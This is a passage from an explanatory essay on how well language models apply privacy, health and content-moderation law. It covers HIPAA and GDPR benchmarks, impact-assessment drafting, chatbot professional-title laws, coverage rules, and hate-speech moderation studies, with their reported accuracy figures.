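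Some of the models' errors are trivial. The models tended to mark a list such as "name, e-mail address and browser type" as one phrase, where the experts marked three. Other errors arise because the policies omit information. A company may process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own, but companies rarely specify in their policies which purposes they justify that way. Many also give an e-mail address without specifying whether it belongs to the company or to its data protection officer. Cory and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong label in both situations.

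The self-review didn't help GPT-4o, whose overall F1 for marked phrases fell from 0.589 to 0.577. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would surely mark phrases more accurately. But the gap between GPT-4o's 0.49 on purposes and GPT-5.2's 94% doesn't measure progress, because GPT-5.2's task was much easier.

### One diagnosis and two recipients

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. It describes each flow by its sender, recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on the transfer. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to organize legal cases and splits the conditions into purpose and consent.

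*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) contrasts a doctor who discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist and a doctor who brings it up with friends at a dinner party. That pair changes the purpose along with the recipient. In the following version, only the recipient differs:

| Fact | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alex's doctor | Alex's doctor |
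| Recipient | A psychiatrist who will treat Alex | Alex's employer |
| Subject | Alex | Alex |
| Information | Diagnosis of depression, from the ordinary medical record | The same |
| Purpose | To help Alex recover | To help Alex recover |
| Consent | Alex has signed nothing | Alex has signed nothing |
| Result under HIPAA | Lawful | Unlawful |

HIPAA lets a doctor share a patient's information with another provider for treatment without the patient's written authorization. Telling an employer isn't treatment, even if the doctor means well, so the second message needs Alex's authorization unless a narrow exception applies, such as one for workers' compensation. If Alex signs a valid authorization that names the employer, the second message becomes lawful with the same wording.

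The recipient also affects how much the doctor may send. HIPAA generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary for their purpose, but according to the summary of the law in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026), this limit does not apply to disclosures to a provider for treatment or to the patient. The psychiatrist could therefore receive Alex's whole record, while an insurer paying one bill should normally get only the relevant part.

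Whether HIPAA applies also depends on the sender. It binds most healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but not a friend who repeats what Alex told her. *Parajudica* (2025) notes that the law may regulate data in one system of records but not identical data in another.

### HIPAA and GDPR cases

PrivaCI-Bench includes 214 HIPAA cases that an earlier project took from court records. A model must decide whether HIPAA permits each disclosure, prohibits it or doesn't cover it. The labels follow the provisions that a court found the parties had obeyed or broken. Court findings are a firmer basis for labels than a language model's judgments because, as *PrivacyAlign* (2026) argues, testing against a model's labels measures agreement with that model's opinions. Three of the PrivaCI-Bench researchers also checked a sample of 30 HIPAA cases and accepted every label.

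This table gives the models' accuracy in early 2025. "With search" means that a keyword search added provisions to the prompt.

| Model | HIPAA | HIPAA with search | GDPR | GDPR with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.3% | – | 90.7% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 88.3% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 70.1% | – | 80.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 71.5% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
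| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 65.0% | 72.3% | 43.4% |

The GDPR scores are less impressive than they look, because more than three quarters of the GDPR cases are violations, and a program that answered "prohibited" every time would beat Mistral. In addition, the violations come from real enforcement decisions, while the lawful examples come from companies' privacy policies and invented scenarios, so a model could score well by detecting which kind of document a case resembles.

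Search helped all three models on HIPAA but hurt all three on the GDPR, probably because it often retrieved GDPR provisions that didn't apply. Accuracy rose on both laws when the researchers instead supplied the applicable provision and a list of the sender, recipient and other facts. GPT-4o had drawn up the list from the same case descriptions, so the list probably helped by organizing the facts rather than adding new ones. But a company checking replies live has nobody to pick out the right provision for each one.

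In October 2026, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, gave the 214 HIPAA cases to six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The most accurate was GPT-5.4-mini, which matched the court-based label in 87.8% of cases. But it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. With so few violations in the set, a program that never reported one and got every other case right would score

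$$\frac{214 - 20}{214} \approx 90.7\%$$

A hospital that used GPT-5.4-mini to screen disclosures could have a checker with impressive accuracy that approves more than half of the unlawful ones.

DeepSeek R1's score from early 2025 is three cases higher than GPT-5.4-mini's. The prompts were different, so this doesn't show that newer models are worse, but it isn't evidence of progress either. Thornton and colleagues ran each model only once. They also didn't supply the text of HIPAA, and models given the relevant provision might catch more of the 20 violations. Twenty violations are also too few to rank models on the errors that matter most.

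Scores are higher on the privacy cases that Hu and colleagues collected from the web. The best general model, GLM-4.5, had an average F1 of 93.65% on major laws including the GDPR, the EU AI Act and California's consumer privacy law. Llama Guard 3, which uses fixed categories of harm, scored 19% on HIPAA. Sadhu and colleagues found that the wording of these case descriptions often reveals the answer, so GLM-4.5's score is little evidence of its legal judgment.

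### Facts that the case leaves out

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks require models to judge cases that are missing legally important facts. It uses an example like this one: a case description says only that a user agreed to a chatbot's terms, and that the company relies on this consent to process her data. Most models would call the consent valid, but if she is a 12-year-old in the EU, the GDPR requires a parent's consent. Even knowing her age may not be enough, because the GDPR sets the limit at 16 but lets countries lower it to 13. A 14-year-old can consent alone in Belgium but not in Germany.

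ContextLens asks a model about each relevant GDPR provision separately, rather than for an overall verdict on the case, and allows the answer "not sure". Ordinary code then combines the answers in a fixed order, starting with whether the law applies at all, followed by special conditions such as the rules on children, then ordinary provisions, and last the law's general principles. If a special condition and a general principle conflict, the special condition takes precedence. The system also lists every provision for which the model answered "not sure".

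Nearly all of the 1,228 GDPR and AI Act cases in the test had at least one such provision. This somewhat overstates the problem, because many provisions in a long regulation would not change the result, and the count depends on the model's own uncertainty judgments. But it also casts doubt on the gold labels. If a description doesn't mention the user's age, the label "permitted" assumes that she is an adult, and the cautious answer "not sure" is scored as wrong.

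A chatbot operator can often ask the user for the missing fact or look it up, which isn't possible in a benchmark. For access to records, Thornton and colleagues recommend removing the language model from the decision completely. They invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, giving 2,520 person-document pairs. A short program releases a document only if the person's role is on the document's access list and, for documents about individuals, the person has an authorized relationship with the subject. A doctor can therefore open her own patients' charts but not everyone's.

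With labels written by hand, the program made every decision as intended, which it was built to do. The researchers then had language models write the labels instead:

| Model | Access lists fully correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied over five labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
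| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The same models correctly classified a document's sensitivity 82% to 86% of the time, except for Opus, at 78%. A document's text shows that it contains a diagnosis, but not which staff the clinic wants to see it. HIPAA doesn't fully specify this either, because it leaves much of the detail to each clinic. A majority vote over five attempts didn't solve the problem. With Sonnet 5, the vote led to 66 wrongful releases, more than any single attempt did.

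One administrator wrote the correct labels, and another might have written different access lists, so the low scores partly measure how well models guess one clinic's preferences. The variation between repeated labelings is unrelated to those preferences, and it means a patient's privacy could depend on which run the clinic kept.

### Drafting an impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before a company processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. A hospital that wants a chatbot to read patient records would very probably need one. Article 35(7) doesn't prescribe a format, but the assessment must include a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks, and the measures to address them.

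In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models draft such an assessment for a fictional case. Each model wrote 20 drafts with each of four prompts. The scores below show how consistently the same fields appeared across drafts, with a maximum of 1.00.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
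| Model chooses the sections | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Text of Article 35(7) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Plain summary of its four parts | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| List of 21 required items | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A detailed checklist made three of the models much more consistent, while the text of the law made little difference. Claude's and Ministral's drafts included the most required fields but varied far more than Qwen's.

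Every model always included the risks, the categories of people and data, and the technical safeguards. On average, the models included the mechanisms for ensuring compliance less than half the time. Some also left out how long the company would keep the data, who was responsible for processing it, or the residual risk that remains after the safeguards. Leaving out the residual risk can hide another legal duty, because a company must consult the regulator before processing the data if that risk is still high.

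For comparison, the same models filled in part of an EU battery passport, a product record with fixed fields for materials and hazardous substances. The consistency score was 1.00 in most tests and never below 0.77, and the models almost always included the required fields. But only 13 of the 400 files passed every technical check. Bücheler and colleagues suggest that the EU should specify more precisely what such documents must contain. In the meantime, a company can write its own checklist with a lawyer.

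The researchers scored the assessments for the presence and completeness of each item in a template they had made by combining two published ones. An invented retention period could therefore earn full marks. A model can organize the information a company provides, but the company has to supply the actual retention period.

### What a health chatbot may say

Some health laws directly restrict the words chatbots can use. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's rules on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. AI products and their advertising may not use terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation.

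Most of the evidence for such a violation is in the conversation, so an output check suits this law fairly well. Ordinary code can find "M.D." or "licensed psychologist", but it would flag a harmless suggestion to see a licensed psychologist and miss "in my twenty years of treating patients", so a language model has to judge what the words imply. The companion chatbot that plays a nurse probably doesn't break this law by mentioning a night shift, since it isn't offering care, but it probably does if it then advises the user to double her dose of a medicine.

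Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. As enacted, it bars companies from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients, or produce treatment plans that no professional has reviewed and approved. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

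Suppose that a system writes, "Write down the thought that frightens you, then list the evidence against it." The sentence describes a common exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy, and its status in Illinois depends on the product around it:

| Where the sentence appears | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A public self-help guide that doesn't claim to be therapy | Exempt |
| A treatment plan that a licensed therapist has reviewed and approved | Lawful |
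| A chat with a product sold as an "AI therapist", with no professional involved | Unlawful |
| A reply from a general chatbot to someone who mentions anxiety | Open to argument |

The operator can settle the question once for each of the first three products by checking its advertising and whether a professional is involved, which no filter on individual replies can do. The general chatbot is harder because a conversation can drift from explaining anxiety to setting a daily program of exercises.

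### Applying medical coverage rules

Insurers pay for many treatments only if the patient meets written criteria, and they often require approval in advance, known as prior authorization. Suppose that a policy covers an MRI scan of the lower back only after six weeks of physical therapy without improvement, unless the doctor suspects cancer. The rule is precise, but applying it depends on what the medical record contains:

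| Medical record | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Therapy from March 2 to April 20, pain unchanged | Criteria met |
| Three weeks of therapy, no suspicion of cancer | Criteria not met |
| Three weeks of therapy, but the doctor suspects cancer | Criteria met through the exception |
| "Has tried physical therapy", with no dates | Unknown |

The last record may belong to a patient who completed eight weeks of therapy at another clinic. A system that answers "not met" would deny her the scan because of missing paperwork. The system should ask the doctor for the therapy dates instead.

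Under a California law in force since 2025, only a physician or another qualified licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The output constraint for an insurer's system is therefore that it may pass a probable denial to a clinician but may not issue one.

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* describes a system with a similar safeguard: a qualified human reviewer must make the final decision on a claim and may use the system's probability score only as support. The safeguard is sensible, but the system's guidance cites a passage from a HIPAA summary about when an organization may disclose patient information without permission. The printed passage doesn't mention human review of claims, so a reviewer who didn't open the citation would believe that HIPAA contains this duty.

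The test plan for an SB 243 checker would also work for insurance coverage rules, with clinicians replacing the lawyers. Insurers' past decisions would make poor gold labels because patients who appeal a denial often win. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would repeat the wrongful denials, including the ones patients never appealed.

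## Results in content moderation

Social platforms apply two kinds of rules when deciding which posts stay up. A platform's own policy is part of its contract with users and can ban legal content, such as nudity or spam. National law usually bans much less, but it binds the platform even when its policy allows a post.

When a platform removes a post, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to tell the user whether it relied on the law or on its own terms. A user who is given the wrong ground will base their appeal on the wrong arguments.

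### What a criminal statute asks

Platforms write their policies so that a moderator or a model can apply them to a post within seconds. Legislators write criminal statutes for courts, which hear evidence about what the speaker intended and who received the message. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, has roughly this structure:

$$\text{offense} = g \land (h \lor v \lor d) \land q \land i$$

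The speaker must target a protected group or one of its members ($g$). The speaker must also incite hatred ($h$), call for violent or arbitrary measures ($v$), or attack people's human dignity by insulting or maligning them ($d$). The statement must be likely to disturb the public peace ($q$), and the speaker must act intentionally ($i$). A slur filter detects, at best, some signs of $h$, $v$ and $d$.

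Defamation depends even more on facts outside the post. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of a user who writes in a local group that the owner of a bakery poisons his customers. Under German law, the same words can have three different results:

| Fact outside the post | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The author knows that the claim is false | Intentional defamation, section 187 |
| The author believes a rumor that nobody can prove | Defamation, section 186 |
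| The claim is true and the author can prove it | Neither offense |

If the author had only called the baker an idiot, the relevant offense would be insult under section 185. A checker that sees only the post can detect a damaging factual claim, but it must return "unknown" on whether the claim is a crime.

### Models and hate speech statutes

*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) split the EU's rules on incitement into legal elements and trained classifiers on annotated posts. A legal expert settled the annotators' disagreements. One version predicted directly whether a post was punishable. Another used separate models to predict the target and the conduct, then combined their outputs with a decision tree.

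| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Separate elements and decision tree | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The F1 scores are close, but the two systems would treat users quite differently. About 4% of the posts were punishable, or 40 in every 1,000. Per 1,000 posts, the direct classifier would catch about 11 of those 40 and wrongly flag five lawful posts, while the tree would catch about 17 and wrongly flag 25. Unlike the direct classifier, the tree shows which element went wrong. Some of its models recognized groups and calls for violence fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.83, but the model for inciting hatred almost always failed.

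Unlike those classifiers, language models can take legal text as input, but they don't necessarily use it. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) supplied models with legal text and found that they often relied on what they had learned in training instead. Smaller classifiers trained for the task could do better than the large models. Tests by Sadhu and colleagues (2026) with deleted and swapped rules suggest that language models' reliance on training extends well beyond hate speech.

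German researchers are still working on the problem. GermEval, a 2026 competition, included a task on whether social media posts are offenses under sections 185 to 187. One entry, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), gives the model information about those sections along with similar examples. The paper describes current systems as only partly sensitive to legal thresholds. It cites 2025 work by Ludwig and colleagues, who tested models on section 130 using prompts with more or less abstract legal knowledge. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) combines symbolic rules with a neural model for online hate speech, an approach similar to the earlier decision tree.

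Figures on how often lawyers agree with each other about these statutes are hard to find, and comparing a model with a single expert doesn't measure that agreement. The closest substitutes come from studies that define hate speech more loosely. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that an expert agreed with the majority of ordinary annotators on 88.3% of 120 TikTok comments, with a kappa of 0.73. In a pilot with 200 comments, the annotators were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority considered harmless, but on only 30% of those it considered anti-immigrant. Language models flagged more comments than people did, and the expert's labels confirmed this. Lawyers applying section 130 would also have to judge intent and the risk to public peace, so they might well disagree more often.

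### Helping users report illegal posts

Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice must explain why the content is illegal. Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether AI can help people do this. They recruited 489 paid participants in Germany through the website Prolific and analyzed answers from the 450 who remained after exclusions. Each participant saw 12 posts. Two were illegal under German law because they displayed banned symbols, incited crime or hatred, or offered drugs for sale. ChatGPT drafted the scenarios from real court cases, and two of the researchers checked them.

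Participants had to choose the provision that each illegal post broke. A third worked alone, a third saw one provision suggested by an AI with a short reason, and a third saw an AI's arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| Kind of help | Correct provision when the AI was right | Correct provision when the AI was wrong |
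|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw one suggestion chose the wrong provision more than half the time. Plausible mistakes, such as suggesting incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred, misled participants the most. People more easily rejected suggestions unrelated to the post.

Which design produces more correct reports depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is $a$, the single suggestion is better when

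$$86.7a + 46.0(1-a) > 82.0a + 74.0(1-a)$$

which requires $a$ to be above about 0.86. Even this may be too generous to the single suggestion, because its 4.7-point lead when the AI was right could be due to chance. The arguments also took longer to use, with a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204. The study can't show what $a$ would be for a real assistant, since the researchers decided when the AI made mistakes.

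Better choices didn't lead to better explanations. People working alone received slightly lower ratings than people given a single suggestion on all four measures of explanation quality, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make users' explanations worse than those of people working alone.

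The study also offers little evidence about whether AI help leads people to report lawful posts, because the researchers excluded participants who had reported harmless posts. They did measure what they call over-removal. After the AI suggested too broad a provision, 81.5% of participants shown one suggestion and 91.7% of those shown arguments chose a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account. But these posts were illegal under another provision, so removing them may have been right.

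### The written policy as a prompt

Older moderation systems learned a policy indirectly, from thousands of posts that people had labeled. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) describe the newer practice of putting the written policy directly into a language model's instructions. Guard models that accept any policy work the same way. The researchers point out that a large set of labels smoothed over individual misunderstandings, whereas a badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every verdict.

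Researchers tested how the wording and format of a moderation policy affect GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. The model had to sort 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". Moderators at a music platform had already labeled these requests. The researchers then rewrote the policy in several ways while trying to keep its meaning. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. Its accuracy also changed when they put the same policy into the structured data formats XML, YAML or JSON.

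Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise wording, had almost identical average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%. Yet they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Equal averages leave a lot of room for this. If each version is wrong about 21% of requests and the mistakes never overlap, the two disagree on

$$2 \times 0.21 = 42\%$$

of them. The real share was probably much lower, and ordinary variation between runs may account for part of it. But a company that compared only the averages would conclude that the edit had changed nothing.

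Adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though some categories benefited more than others. A team that adds examples should therefore retest every category. Stronger models that reason before answering are probably less sensitive to layout than GPT-4o-mini.

Palla and colleagues also worry that companies will write rules that models handle well instead of the rules they want. A ban on a list of words is easier to enforce than a rule that allows satire. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that communities need deliberation and appeals to work out what their rules mean.

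### Right labels without the rule structure

Even with a good prompt, a model may reach the right label without working through the policy. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps between policy and label. Experts extracted 93 small rules and 92 relations between them from the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. For example, a policy may ban depictions of sexual violence but allow them when the user shares them to condemn the violence, so the exception overrides the ban.

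The test has 2,166 cases, each with an image and a text. In 1,248 of them, the outcome could change depending on a missing fact, such as whether the audience includes children or whether the purpose is medical. The table gives scores on a scale of 0 to 100. All rows except the last use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVAGuard-7B | Human experts |
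|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | 69.3 | 68.8 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 55.9 | 91.2 |
| Identify how rules relate | 63.4 | 64.8 | 55.5 | 37.1 | 4.7 | 86.7 |
| Decide whether a fact is missing | 58.6 | 38.6 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 48.7 | 88.9 |
| Give the outcome once the fact is supplied | 67.1 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 49.6 | 91.5 |
| Get every outcome right for the same case | 34.7 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 84.2 |

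LLaVAGuard, a guard model for images, scored highest of all the models at recognizing prohibited content, at 83.7. But it could almost never identify how one rule affects another. A platform that used it to enforce a ban with exceptions might remove the banned images along with the news reports and medical pictures that the policy allows.

Qwen and Gemini gave about equally good outcomes, although Gemini was almost 28 points better at identifying how the rules relate. This result fits the researchers' argument that a right label is weak evidence that a model applied the policy. It doesn't prove the argument, because the researchers didn't count the cases in which a model gave the right label for the wrong reason. A model might also apply an exception correctly without being able to classify it as an "override". In addition, the relations test has only 92 items.

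The scores for noticing a missing fact look weaker when compared with simple baselines. Based on the published case counts, always answering that a fact is missing would score about 37, and guessing by coin toss would score about 50. Gemini barely beat the first baseline, and GPT-5.4 barely beat the second. Spelling out the rules and their relations in the prompt changed the models' scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

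Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models decide too readily when they should wait for more information, but their detailed results point to a more general unreliability. Claude's accuracy was 7.4% when neither the text, the image nor the two together contained enough information, and 8.2% when each of them was sufficient. A model that was merely too eager to decide would easily have beaten 8.2% in the second case.

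Newer models have replaced all of these and would probably score higher. Models also helped produce the labels. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judged every case twice, and experts reviewed every case on which the four judgments differed. The experts also audited a random 300 of the cases on which all four matched.

### Errors at the scale of a platform

Before policy-reading models became common, many websites bought commercial moderation services, which made cruder mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of these services, run by OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often treated a word for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They blocked replies that argued against hate speech, slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also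 missed hate expressed through hints instead of slurs, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

Audits like this use datasets with a lot of hate speech, but hate speech is rare on real platforms. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy, not any country's law. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 overall and 0.62 for German.

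No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. Many of the classifiers' false alarms were tweets that were rude without attacking a protected group, or that quoted hate to discuss it. GPT-5.1's prompt may have added to its false alarms because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Some of the tweets it wrongly flagged may therefore have been hateful under the prompt's broader definition.

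The older classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets than for classifying them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, reviewers who checked the top 3,200 would find about 145, or one in every 22 tweets they read. If three people review each tweet at 100 tweets an hour each, as Tonneau and colleagues assume, the review takes 96 hours of work. At $20 an hour, that costs about $13 for each hateful tweet found.

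The researchers also simulated a system that prioritized tweets with many early likes and replies, since more people see those. With the number of moderators that Twitter later reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% would have cost 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue for English and about $21 million a year for German. A German law in force at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because platforms spend too little on removing it, not because of technical limits.

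The simulation supports the claim that more reviewers would find much more hate. It is weaker evidence that their moderation would be accurate, because it assumes that reviewers recognize every hateful tweet they see and remove it before it spreads further. It doesn't count the lawful or permitted tweets they would remove by mistake, and reviewers who agree with each other only moderately would make such mistakes. The comparison with fines also mixes Twitter's policy with German law, which bans fewer posts than the policy did. But deciding whether a post is criminal takes longer than 36 seconds and requires someone with legal training.

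### Legal risk and lawful speech

Critics of such laws fear that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe. The arithmetic that favored showing California's chatbot notice in every conversation explains why. If a wrongful removal costs the platform $1 in lost goodwill, and leaving up an illegal post costs it an expected $50 in fines and legal fees, removal is cheaper whenever the probability that the post is illegal exceeds

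$$\frac{1}{1+50} \approx 2\%$$

At that threshold, about 49 of every 50 borderline posts that the platform removes are lawful. Each unnecessary removal silences someone, whereas an unnecessary notice does the user little harm, and the platform leaves the harm of removal out of its calculation. Under the DSA, fines can reach 6% of a large platform's worldwide annual revenue. A platform with an automated checker can lower its threshold for millions of posts at once by changing one number.

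The Twitter data don't show this happening in Germany. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages, despite the threat of fines. But Tonneau and colleagues note that the German law fined platforms for reporting and procedural failures, so the pressure to remove posts may have been weak. They also didn't measure how many lawful posts Twitter removed because it feared the law.

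Defenders of automated rules answer that a written, testable rule at least makes mistakes visible. People can read the rule and find the gap in it, whereas a moderator's quick decision leaves little to examine. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators split over a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. The written definition of hate speech covered the "glorification of hate" but didn't mention genocide denial. The rule's writers could add a sentence about denial, then rerun old cases to see what else it changed.

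Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a policy prompt and the reason for it. With such a log, a platform could identify which wording led to a particular post's removal. The DSA lets users act on this information by complaining to the platform and then taking the dispute to a certified outside body.

This answer works only if the rule in the notice produced the verdict. In Sadhu and colleagues' audit, the guard model LPG usually named the right rule, yet it still reported a violation after they changed that rule to permit the conduct. A user who appeals against the stated rule would then be disputing a rule that had nothing to do with the removal. Platforms can test for this with pairs of posts, such as one that attacks a group and one that quotes the attack to condemn it. Hartmann and colleagues showed that outsiders can run such tests with no more access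 than a paying customer has. Platforms should publish the share of lawful posts they wrongly remove, broken down by the group each post concerns.

Appeals alone would be misleading, because many people never appeal and some stop posting. A platform needs to review a random sample of its removals as well as those that users contest.

A platform should also be careful about citing the law as its reason for removing a post. If it can't establish what the woman who posted about the bakery knew, it has no good basis for telling her that she committed defamation. It could remove the post under its own policy against unsupported accusations and cite that policy. The notice would be accurate, but if her claim is true, the platform would still have removed a lawful warning about a dangerous bakery.
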